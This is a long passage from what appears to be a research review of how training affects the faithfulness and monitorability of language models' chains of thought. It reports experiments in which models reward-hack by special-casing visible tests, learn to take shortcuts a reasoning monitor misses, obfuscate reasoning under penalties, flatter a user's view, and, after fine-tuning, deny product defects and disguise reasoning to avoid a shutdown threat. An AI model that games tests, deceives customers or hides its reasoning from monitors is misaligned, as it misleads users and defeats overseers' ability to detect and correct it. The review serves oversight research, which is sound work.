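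Most of the losses occurred because the models' behaviour became less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the rest, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes in about half of its attempts for patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. It still described raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably matched that reasoning. On this set of questions, the score fell from 77% to 12%. It is debatable whether this is a loss of faithfulness, since no explanation can make an erratic model predictable, but a reader who trusted the explanation would still be misled.

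Monitorability held up much better. Lewis-Lim's team tested whether a monitor could tell that a user's views had swayed the model's advice, and no version's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer, scores usually fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with its shortest target, which lowered every model's score by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

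The amount of compression mattered more than the final length. Olmo3-7B under L1's shortest target still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A model seems to drop the admission when it is forced to cut most of its usual text, while a model that was already brief can keep it.

These results fit the losses that Anwar's team found when they trained a model to reason more briefly. Their judge looked for complete reasoning, which may take thousands of tokens, whereas a model can admit in one sentence that a user's opinion influenced its answer. A moderate length penalty therefore looks fairly safe for an overseer who wants to know about outside influences, and riskier for one who wants to check the argument or predict the next decision. Lewis-Lim's team did not test agents, whose misbehaviour can take many steps to explain.

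### Rewarding the monitor for being right

The penalty at the start of this section applied to attempts that the monitor found suspicious. A developer could instead give an extra point whenever the monitor's verdict is correct. Of the two attempts that took a shortcut, the one whose reasoning mentioned it would then earn 2 points and the other only 1, so the reward would favor honesty.

MacDermott and colleagues (2025) tried grading the reasoning text, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. Anwar and colleagues tentatively attribute this to how little information the model gets from a yes-or-no reward. GRPO may add to the problem because it learns by comparing rewards within a group of attempts. If a monitor catches a model's shortcuts only 1.4% of the time, as it did with the coding model in Anwar's experiments, a group of eight attempts that all take the shortcut has about an 11%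 chance of including one that gets caught. In the other 89% of groups, no attempt earns the bonus, so the model learns nothing from it.

Fu and colleagues had somewhat more success. They could raise measured monitorability by rewarding the monitor's accuracy, by fine-tuning, or by having the model learn from its own attempts, but the improvement varied between models and tasks. They didn't compare the three methods under matched training conditions, so we can't rank them from these results. They also say that higher scores don't establish greater faithfulness, and they didn't test whether the gains hold when a model is trying to conceal something.

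The larger limitation is that to reward accurate detection of shortcuts, a developer has to know which attempts took them, and could then penalise the shortcuts directly. Anwar's team point out that much of the appeal of reading the reasoning is that it may reveal problems nobody anticipated, and there are no labels to train on for those problems.

### Should developers ever grade reasoning?

thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* takes the strictest position, that developers should train a model only on its output, and never on the method that produced the output or on the technique used to inspect that method. Developers need the inspection technique to learn that something has gone wrong, and training on it removes that source of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the underlying argument in 2022, that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and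 partly for bad ones that the detector misses. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading reasoning, although it found no clear harm in the cases where it did so by accident.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects arguments on both sides and tentatively favours more openness to such training. It quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who warns of an "isolated demand for rigor". Nanda argues that all training rewards some stand-in for the behaviour developers want, and that current practice allows this for a model's behaviour but not for its chain of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for the distinction and thinks whether it is justified depends on facts that researchers don't yet know. The essay adds that today's models behave fairly well after years of training on such stand-ins. It proposes training against some monitors and keeping others for evaluation, and says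 a few results suggest that training against a strong and varied enough set may be safe.

Nanda is right that graded outputs can also hide problems. John Wentworth, whom the essay also quotes, accepts this and objects to training against detectors of bad output as well. But a developer can check an output in other ways, for example by running code on tests the model hasn't seen. Google could tell that its model was mentioning shortcuts less without taking fewer of them, because shortcuts leave traces in the solutions. If a model stopped writing about a wish for power in its reasoning, the developer might have no other way to check whether it still had one.

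A ban on every reward that depends on the reasoning would still be too broad, because it would rule out length penalties, DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, and rewards for a monitor's accuracy. According to Yan and Hewitt, Kaufmann's team found obfuscation when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. This suggests checking whether a reward penalizes the model for writing down something that helps it score well. Google's penalty did this by lowering the reward when the model mentioned shortcuts that raised its score. A reward for writing in English mostly avoids this conflict.

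A ban could also give false reassurance. Redwood Research thinks activists and company staff would be mistaken to focus too much on preventing graded reasoning, because spillover and fine-tuning on older models' text may well do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading. Those risks are a reason to measure monitorability throughout training, whether or not grading is banned, but they do little to justify penalising admissions. Anwar's team have shown that further training can repair some of the damage, but a developer has to notice the damage first.

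## Can training make the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A developer could reward a model for needing its written reasoning to reach the answer, or for writing reasoning that leads a reader to the same answer. These rewards don't judge what the reasoning discloses, so the model faces no penalty for mentioning a shortcut and has less incentive to hide one. Outcome rewards alone don't reliably make the answer depend on the reasoning. On many of the 40 puzzle tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, the model learned to answer without using what it wrote.

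### Teaching the steps before reinforcement learning

Yu's team first tried showing the model how to reason. They picked eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both ended near zero. CIR measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, and SR measures whether a reader can get the answer from that reasoning alone. The tasks included rotating a grid of numbers, counting the 1s in a binary number, small sudokus and problems from the board game Go.

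They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write out solutions as a teacher would for a student, in enough detail for a verifier to reach the same answer. They then fine-tuned the model on 2 to 512 of these solutions before ordinary RLVR. They left the final answers out of the fine-tuning because they wanted to teach a way of working through the task.

Even two worked solutions were enough to stop both scores from collapsing during reinforcement learning. With 512, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.75. Accuracy stalled early without worked solutions but kept improving for longer with the larger sets.

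Imitation could explain some of the rise in SR, since a model can copy a teacher's style without using what it writes. It doesn't explain the rise in CIR well, because CIR is calculated from the model's own answer probabilities when its text is cut short. More likely, the fine-tuning taught the model some useful steps that the outcome reward could then reinforce.

This approach is limited because someone has to supply the worked solutions. A developer training the strongest model available can't copy them from a stronger one, although two or eight solutions per task might be few enough for people to write.

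### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

Yu's team also tried to get the same effect without a teacher, by adding one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR

reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

The weights α and β set how much the auxiliary reward counts. For SR, GPT-4o mini was the verifier for each attempt during training. To save computation, the team cut the text for CIR at ten evenly spaced points instead of after every token.

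The table shows what the SR reward does to four invented attempts at one question when α is 1.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | GRPO score, outcome reward only | Reward with SR added | GRPO score with SR added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, self-contained reasoning | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, vague reasoning | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, self-contained reasoning | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
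| Wrong answer, vague reasoning | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

With the outcome reward alone, training reinforces vague reasoning as strongly as clear reasoning when both end in the right answer. Adding SR gives a positive score only to the attempt that is both right and clear. But it also gives a clear attempt at a wrong answer the same score as a vague attempt at a right one, which could have lowered accuracy.

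In practice it didn't. Weights of 1 gave the best results, raising CIR and SR while final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. In three further runs with a CIR weight of 0.8, the models learned more slowly at first but ended with about the same accuracy. The team didn't repeat the SR runs because of the cost of calling GPT-4o mini. On tasks the model could hardly do at the start, neither reward reliably improved accuracy, since neither contains information about how to solve the task.

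Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. This is encouraging because gaming one measure wouldn't necessarily raise the other. A model could raise its CIR by getting worse at answering when interrupted, but its SR wouldn't rise because that wouldn't help a verifier who reads only the text. Writing tidy text that the model itself ignores could raise SR but not CIR.

Copying the question into the reasoning would also raise SR, but it can't explain all of the gains, because they remained under the stricter score that removes paraphrases of the question. Yu's team used that score only as a check, though, and a model trained for longer might still learn to copy the question. GPT-4o mini supplied both the SR reward and the main SR measurements, so some of the text may have become clearer mainly to GPT-4o mini.

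The published examples show both improvement and its limits. In one task, the model must rotate a two-by-two grid clockwise by 810 degrees. After ordinary RLVR, it describes steps that would turn the grid the wrong way, without showing any grid. After training with the CIR reward, it writes the starting grid, reduces 810 degrees to 90 and writes the correct result.

When asked to count the 1s in the binary form of 102,202,527, the same kind of model writes out a string of binary digits and answers 16. The string contains eight 1s, and the true count is 17, so the model didn't get 16 by counting the digits it wrote. CIR does little to detect this because it leaves the answer in the text. If a model becomes confident in 16 only when it states that answer, CIR will be high regardless of what came before. The auxiliary rewards produced more concrete steps and calculations, but these can still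 be wrong or have no effect on the answer.

### A dependence reward that had no clear effect

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried a similar reward on an assistant that follows a conversation among several people and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time, for instance when someone has made a factual mistake that needs correcting.

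The experiment used Qwen3-8B, which can run with its reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, it did so at 23%, but it stayed silent at 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3%.

Their reward gave a bonus for right decisions that depended on the reasoning:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. "Dep" is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a right decision is therefore 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short changes it and 1 if not, and the reward for a wrong decision is 0.

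Cutting the reasoning short can change a decision either because it removes something the model needed or because the interruption pushes the model towards its behaviour with reasoning off, which is to speak almost every time. To separate these effects, Mendi and Bent also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Before training, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with filler changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is their estimate of how much the content of the reasoning mattered, beyond the presence of some text.

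They trained three models with the bonus and three with a reward for accuracy alone:

| Training | Content effect in each run (percentage points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Accuracy reward | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy reward with dependence bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 | 8.4 |

Neither reward clearly improved decision quality. The average is higher with the bonus, but all six trained models ended below the untrained one, and the three accuracy runs differ from each other by up to 18 points. If Mendi and Bent had done only the second run of each kind, the bonus would have seemed to add 18 points, and if they had done only the third, it would have seemed to subtract almost 5.

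Their explanation is that a model can earn the bonus by making its answer depend on whether reasoning is present, regardless of what the reasoning says. For example, a model could decide from the conversation alone but always speak if its reasoning is interrupted. It would earn the bonus every time it correctly stayed silent, and silence is right 87% of the time.

This flaw in the reward may not be why the training failed. In the original setup, all eight attempts at a question earned the same reward about 15 times in 16, so most questions taught the model nothing. A later run with more varied attempts reduced this to about 3 in 16 without improving the model's decisions. But the results for that run cover only decision quality, so they don't show whether the stronger signal changed how much the decisions depended on the reasoning.

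### Why did the two studies get different results?

| | Yu and colleagues | Mendi and Bent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Puzzles with many possible answers | Speak or stay silent |
| Use of the reasoning before the reward | Often little | Some |
| Auxiliary reward | CIR (graded) or SR (yes or no) | Yes or no |
| Paid for wrong answers too | Yes | No |
| Training questions | 20,000 per task | About 2,400 |
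| Test with neutral filler | No | Yes |
| Repeated runs | Three for CIR, to check accuracy | Three for each reward |

The task is probably the most important difference. Writing the grid after each operation helps a model reach the final grid, so a reward can encourage useful steps. Choosing whether to speak or stay silent may take more judgement than calculation, and there may be no series of steps to write down. The choice also leaves less for a reward to measure. Mendi and Bent found that measures based on the answer's probability stopped working on their task, because the model gave its decision a probability close to 1 with or without sound reasoning.

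Their model also needed less correction. They trained simple classifiers to predict its decision from its internal activations. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the classifiers did little better than one that saw only the words of the conversation. By the end, they were almost perfect. The model seems to have decided late in the reasoning, whereas many of Yu's models had settled on an answer before they wrote anything.

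The size of the bonus is a less likely explanation, because GRPO can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in score, as it does with length penalties.

Without a filler test, there is some doubt about Yu's results, because CIR also rewards a model for doing badly when interrupted. The rise in SR suggests that doing badly when interrupted doesn't explain the whole gain, since the verifier reads only finished text. Running the filler test on the CIR-trained models would show how much of the gain depends on the content of the reasoning.

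Mendi and Bent recommend building such a control into the reward. One way would be to give the bonus only when half of the real reasoning preserves the decision and filler of the same length doesn't. The imagined model would then never get the bonus, since both kinds of interruption would make it speak.

Repeated runs matter more for the auxiliary rewards than for the worked solutions. The gains from worked solutions were large and mostly grew with the number of solutions, which would be unlikely if they were due to chance.

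### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

*FaithRL* adjusts the score for each step of the reasoning instead of giving every token in an attempt the same score. It uses questions that a model can answer only by combining facts from several documents, and the datasets identify the facts each question needs. During training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model checks whether those facts support each sentence of the reasoning.

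The method multiplies the GRPO score of each token by a weight M. Let V be 1 if the token's sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't:

M = (1 − α)V + α, if the attempt's score is positive

M = (1 − α)(1 − V) + α, if it is zero or negative

Here α controls how much the support matters. At 1, every weight is 1 and the evidence makes no difference. At 0, which worked best, the weights have this effect:

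| | Supported sentence | Unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt with a positive score | Fully reinforced | No change |
| Attempt with a negative score | No change | Fully penalised |

Training therefore no longer reinforces bad reasoning that happens to precede a lucky guess, or discourages good steps that precede a mistake at the end.

The method also changes the reward for the answer to discourage guessing. A right answer adds the model's original rate of wrong answers to the reward, and a wrong answer subtracts its original rate of right ones. Saying "I don't know" to an answerable question scores 0. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 59.2% of the questions in the training benchmark and wrong on 16.3%. With those rates, a guess has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right is above 0.592 ÷ (0.592 + 0.163), or about 78%.

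Training with the new method raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful increase. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen gave about as many right answers with the new method as with GRPO (82.4% and 82.8%) and about half as many wrong ones (7.3% and 14.4%). Some of the improvement carried over to mathematics, which the model had not trained on. On grade-school problems, 74.1% of its steps matched the reference solution, compared with 67.5% after GRPO.

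These are good results for anyone who wants to check reasoning against documents, but the documents can support a step that the model didn't use to reach its answer. In one published example, the question is which song on a greatest-hits album by the rapper Coolio samples Stevie Wonder. The trained model quotes the documents and correctly answers "Gangsta's Paradise". The song is famous enough that the model could have got the answer from its earlier training and found the quotations afterwards, and every quotation would still have counted as supported.

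A step can pass the check even if it misreads the source. In the same example, the document says that the compilation includes songs from three earlier albums, one of them also called *Gangsta's Paradise*. The model takes this to mean that the song itself is on the compilation, yet the paper counts every step as valid. The paper describes the check as one of attribution, not of whether the logic holds.

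Reasoning supported by the evidence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Before training, when Qwen's reasoning used all the evidence a question needed, its answer was right only 72.9% of the time. After training, this rose to 91.2%, so the answers agreed with the text much more often. The model may have started to rely on its text, or it may have separately become better at writing supported reasoning and at answering questions.

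Questions with a missing document partially test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. On one benchmark, the trained model correctly said "I don't know" to 92.4% of them, compared with 81.6% after GRPO, so its answers depend on whether the evidence is present. But the model can read the documents directly, so this doesn't show that the evidence affects the answer through the written steps. Testing that would require changing the steps while keeping the documents the same.

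### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

If training really makes a model use its reasoning, faithfulness should also improve on measures that weren't used in training. Sun and colleagues tested this with a method called FaithMATE. A model wrote 40 chains of thought for each question, and the team scored them on one measure of faithfulness. They then either fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring chain or used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring chain to the lowest-scoring one.

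GRPO wasn't an option because some of the measures are too slow. Cutting the reasoning short and asking the model for an answer takes about 0.04 seconds per question. The weight-based measure takes about 20 minutes because it needs a separate round of unlearning for each step.

Most of the gains carried over, as these counts across three models and two sets of questions show:

| Measure used in training | Measure used for testing | Cases that improved |
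|---|---|---|
| Text-based | Weight-based | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Weight-based | Text-based | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Text-based | A different text-based one | 96 of 144 (67%) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the weight-based measure is the more dependable target, but the counts give this only limited support. The paper reports 47 of 55 for the second row, which leaves out five cases from one poorly performing model, four of which got worse, yet it keeps that model in the other two rows. With all cases included, gains carried over between the two families about equally often in both directions.

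The gains were also small. Training on the weight-based measure raised it by an average of about 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.03 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the truncation test, the measure closest to CIR, produced about two thirds of that gain on the first set but less than a quarter on the second.

The best text-based target was a test that replaces the reasoning with dots and counts a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. On both sets, training on this test improved the weight-based measure by about 80% as much as training on that measure directly. Mendi and Bent's results would suggest caution about such a test, because a model can pass it by depending on the presence of reasoning rather than its content. But that kind of dependence shouldn't make an answer more sensitive to unlearning a particular fact, so at least some of the gain on these questions probably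 reflects dependence on the content.

Training for one of the text-based measures often worsened another. When the team trained models to change their answers if a mistake appeared in the reasoning, the models became less stable under harmless rewording in 8 of 12 cases. A model that follows its text closely may also react to changes in wording that shouldn't matter.

Average gains can also hide differences between individual questions. For one model, the team listed the 20 chains of thought that improved most on each measure. The weight-based list shared only one to three chains with each text-based list, so the two kinds of measure may rise together on average but respond to different changes.

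Greater dependence on the reasoning doesn't make the reasoning correct either. In one question, the model had to choose which wheel would stop a car fastest. Before training, its reasoning supported dry brake pads, which wasn't an option, and it then chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads, but its reasoning was that water increases friction by acting as "a bonding agent". The answer and the explanation are both wrong, but they agree, and the truncation score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. An overseer could at least find the false step and see how it led to the answer.

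## Can training make the reasoning tell a reader more?

A reader may learn little from written reasoning even if the answer depends on it. Some researchers therefore reward the model for what its reasoning conveys to someone else. An early version is the prover-verifier game, in which one model writes solutions and earns rewards for those that a second model can verify. Kirchner and colleagues used such a game in 2024 to make language models' solutions easier to follow. The game mainly targets legibility, while later methods also test whether the text helps a reader predict what the model will do.

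### Letting other models finish the reasoning

One such method is REMUL, described in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A "speaker" model answers a question, and the researchers cut off its chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines. Three "listener" models continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that reaches the same answer as the speaker, even if that answer is wrong.

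The team trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested it on four other sets. The table shows averages over those four. The last column measures how much of its reasoning the model needs before it can answer correctly, and a higher score means it needs more.

| Reward | Accuracy | Mentions a hint that changed its answer | Need for the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
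| Listeners agree | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Answer is right | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
| Both added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 |
| Mentions hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |

Rewarding agreement made the model more open and less accurate, and rewarding right answers did the opposite. Training on the sum of the two rewards left the model less open and less accurate than the original. During that run, the accuracy part of the reward hardly rose.

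One likely reason is that the agreement reward discourages late corrections. If a speaker corrects a mistake near the end, listeners that start from an earlier cut will often keep the mistake and reach a different answer. A speaker that never corrects itself gets a higher reward, even if it is wrong. The reward weights may also have mattered. A speaker could get up to nine points for agreement but only three for a right answer, whereas Yu's team weighted the outcome reward and their auxiliary rewards equally and lost little accuracy.

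REMUL avoids the conflict by training for the two goals separately. It first rewards agreement, then fine-tunes a small set of extra weights on correct answers, leaving the reasoning out of that second stage. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points and mentions of hints by 2.5. Both gains are small, and the mentions were counted by keyword search. But REMUL improved both measures of openness, while rewarding the model for mentioning hints improved only the mentions.

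The variety of listeners also mattered. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker, accuracy still improved, but most of the gain in openness disappeared. With one randomly chosen listener, most of the gains in both accuracy and openness disappeared.

But listeners can see the question, so they may reach the speaker's answer without using its reasoning. In a stricter test, listeners would have to predict something they couldn't work out from the question alone.

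### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Hase and Potts do this with counterfactual simulation training. A model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue.

Suppose the model answers B with the cue and A without it. If the model says in its reasoning that it deferred to the professor, the simulator can correctly predict that it would answer A without the cue. If it argues for B on other grounds, the simulator will probably predict B and be wrong. A false claim of deference also misleads the simulator, because the model would have answered B anyway. Verbalisation fine-tuning had no such check against false claims, and the model it produced claimed an influence almost every time.

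When the simulator predicts incorrectly, the model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, up to ten times. Training then makes the rewritten text more likely and the original less likely.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, this raised the share of GPT-OSS-120B's cue-influenced answers that a monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. G-mean² rose from about 0.12 to 0.85. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

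The method teaches a model to report what influenced its answer, but doesn't teach it to resist that influence. In one example, a user says they ate the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and suggests that this was no big deal. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but gave other reasons for agreeing. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before.

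Reinforcement learning without rewriting also worked, but less well. It needed more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two, and it lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187. On cues not seen in training, it reached a g-mean² of about 0.45, compared with 0.66 for rewriting.

Training helped less with cues that counted against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect. For these cues, g-mean² in Qwen3-235B rose only from about 0.28 to 0.32, compared with a rise from 0.12 to 0.52 for cues that favored an option.

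Gains were also small when another model changed the question itself instead of just removing the cue, for instance by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. Training on either kind of question didn't improve results on the other, so the method works best when a developer already knows which influence to look for.

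### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar and colleagues designed a reward that doesn't require anyone to choose an influence in advance. They treat a chain of thought as a representation that a monitor reuses for its own task. They argue that if nobody knows what the monitor will need, the chain of thought should contain as much information as possible about the output.

For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, as it would in GRPO. Attempt i consists of reasoning zᵢ and an output oᵢ, and its reward is:

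rᵢ = (1 ÷ |oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log p̄(oᵢ)]

Here p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) is the probability the model gives the output oᵢ after zᵢ, the reasoning from the same attempt, and p̄(oᵢ) is the average probability it gives that output after the reasoning from each of the n attempts. Dividing by |oᵢ|, the output's length in tokens, stops long outputs from dominating.

If there are two attempts, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. If the two probabilities are equal, the reasoning doesn't help predict which output will follow, and the reward is log 1, or 0. If the output is more probable after the other attempt's reasoning, the reward is negative.

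The average reward over many attempts, before dividing by length, estimates the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output. This is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the prompt. The calculation uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so training doesn't expose the model to a particular monitor that it could learn to evade.

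A coding model might describe a general algorithm and then submit code that only returns the expected results for the visible tests. If that code is about equally probable after any of the model's chains of thought, the reward is close to 0. If the model stated the shortcut in its reasoning, the reward would be higher, because the code would be much more probable after that reasoning than after a plan for an honest solution.

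But mutual information doesn't depend on what the words appear to mean. A model could describe an honest solution whenever it was about to cheat, and describe cheating whenever it was about to solve the task honestly. Its reasoning would mislead any reader who didn't know about the reversal, though a reader who did could use it to predict whether the model would cheat.

To discourage this, Anwar's team limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, which is the squared change in each output's probability divided by its original probability, summed over all possible outputs. Suppose some reasoning originally leads to honest code 90% of the time and to a shortcut 10% of the time. Moving to 80% and 20% gives 0.01 ÷ 0.9 + 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or about 0.11. Moving to 10% and 90% gives 0.64 ÷ 0.9 + 0.64 ÷ 0.1, or about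 7.1. The limits in the experiments were never above 1, and a penalty grew whenever the model exceeded them.

The method also focuses training on the least informative attempts. Within each group, it caps scores at the value that separates the top quarter from the rest. If the cap is 0.4, attempts that scored 0.5 and 0.9 both count as 0.4. The model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning even clearer, so it has to improve the rest.

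### Repairing damaged reasoning

The team first tested whether this training could undo three kinds of damage.

The first came from compression, or training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. The new training raised its judged monitorability on GPQA Diamond from 3.48 to 3.66 out of 4, compared with 3.79 before compression. The median chain of thought grew only from 261 tokens to 384, still far below the original 881. The model trained only on GPQA questions, but some of the benefit carried over to other tests:

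| Test questions | Lost monitorability regained | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On one multiple-choice question, the compressed model wrote that many of the options were false and picked H. After the repair, it went through the other nine options before picking H. That gives a reader more to check, although the model may not have needed those steps to find the answer.

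A simple reward for longer reasoning, added to the outcome reward, worked at least as well here. It raised the GPQA score to 3.70, but the chains of thought averaged 754 tokens instead of 515. A developer who can accept longer text may not need the more complicated method to repair this kind of damage.

The second kind came from training against a monitor. The team rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for passing visible tests on short Python problems while avoiding detection, until it took shortcuts in most attempts and the monitor caught almost none of them. They then applied the new training, with no reward for passing tests, and also tried it without some of its parts:

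| Further training | Attempts with shortcuts | Fully correct code | Shortcuts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No focus on the least informative attempts | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

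With the full method, g-mean² rose from about 0.01 to 0.36. Versions missing one part caught a larger share of shortcuts, but they raised many more false alarms and their code was correct less often.

One problem was to write a function that calculates tetrahedral numbers. The damaged model gave the correct formula in its reasoning, then submitted code that returned 35 for an input of 5 and 56 for an input of 6, the two visible tests. After the repair, a model that took the same shortcut wrote in its reasoning that it was handling only those two cases. The monitor still missed more than 60% of shortcuts. On a problem about finding the smallest number in a list, it missed all six shortcuts the repaired models took.

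The third kind of damage came from fine-tuning on invented documents. Following a method from Haskins and colleagues, the team used these documents to teach GPT-OSS-120B to hide product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that reads chains of thought and the threat of a shutdown if it found evidence of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model learned to disguise its own. It denied known defects in 55.6% of cases, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials.

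After the repair, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. These are averages of two runs whose final denial rates differed by about 22 points. The average denial rate was lower earlier in training, at 14% after 500 steps, but rose again by step 700, while detection improved throughout.

Without the limit on changes to its outputs, the model completely stopped denying defects. The limit keeps the model close to its damaged version, which protects the meaning of its text but may also preserve some of its bad behaviour.

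### More disclosure or different behaviour?

After training, a monitor may miss fewer shortcuts because the model discloses more of them, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or because it takes fewer, which they call replacement. The reward doesn't favour either one, since reasoning that openly describes a shortcut can be as informative as reasoning that openly describes an honest solution. Which one training produces depends on what the model can already do and how easily training can bring that out.

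To test whether training had improved the reasoning or the ability to write code from it, the team gave the damaged model the repaired model's reasoning and had it write the code. The damaged model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 12.0% using its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% with the same reasoning. So the damaged model could already write correct code from good reasoning, and the training mostly taught it to produce such reasoning.

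Some of the gain also came from reasoning that revealed more about the same kind of cheating. In 97% of the damaged model's shortcuts, the code checked for an input from the visible tests. The monitor caught 1.4% of shortcuts of this kind before the repair and 42.4% afterwards, so the gain doesn't come just from a switch to more obvious kinds of cheating.

In 768 attempts, the number of shortcuts the monitor missed fell from 654 to about 131. If detection had stayed at 1.4%, the monitor would have missed about 202, so most of the improvement came from the model taking fewer shortcuts. That is good for oversight, but it makes the training less useful for investigating a model suspected of hidden misbehavior, because the training might reduce that behavior without revealing it.

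### Models that nobody had damaged

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 that they had not deliberately damaged. They gave it harmful requests from three benchmarks, and a monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. The table shows the monitor's balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Monitor before | Monitor after | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
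|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 21.9% | 22.8% |

The evidence that the text became more informative is clearest on SORRY-Bench, because the model's behaviour hardly changed there. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations also became more accurate on all three benchmarks.

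The evidence that undamaged models began to use their reasoning more is weaker. The team measured the share of chains of thought with at least one stretch of about eight sentences that changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA, this share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. On ethical questions with a cue towards one answer, it rose from 24% to 32% in a smaller model. Neither increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. The chains of thought also grew to 1.6 to 2.2 times their original length, which gave them more chances to include such a stretch.

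### Length and copying

Longer text can't explain most of the other gains. On the safety benchmarks, the trained model's chains of thought were shorter than before, and rewarding length made the monitor less accurate. In the coding experiment, among chains of thought between 61 and 150 tokens long, the monitor caught 32.0% of shortcuts after the repair, compared with 2.1% before. For compressed reasoning, the advantage at similar lengths was small, with a score of 3.50 against 3.40.

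A model could also earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would then catch more shortcuts, but an overseer who already had the code would learn nothing new. The team found copies in 34.7% of the coding model's chains of thought after training. Deleting the copied parts lowered the detection rate only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Among chains of thought with no copies, the rate was 27.3%, still far above the original 1.4%.

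Copying the final answer into the chain of thought adds little reward. On 50 GPQA questions, replacing the whole chain of thought with the final answer raised the reward by less than 3%. An unrelated chain of thought followed by the right answer scored below zero. The trained model apparently doesn't treat a bare answer in its reasoning as decisive, so the training does little to encourage it to leave out the intermediate steps.

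### What the reward leaves out

More informative reasoning doesn't always have more influence on the answer. Its influence did grow in the coding and product-defect experiments, where CIR rose about sixfold and threefold, respectively. On the safety benchmarks, cutting the reasoning short changed the answers no more than it did before training.

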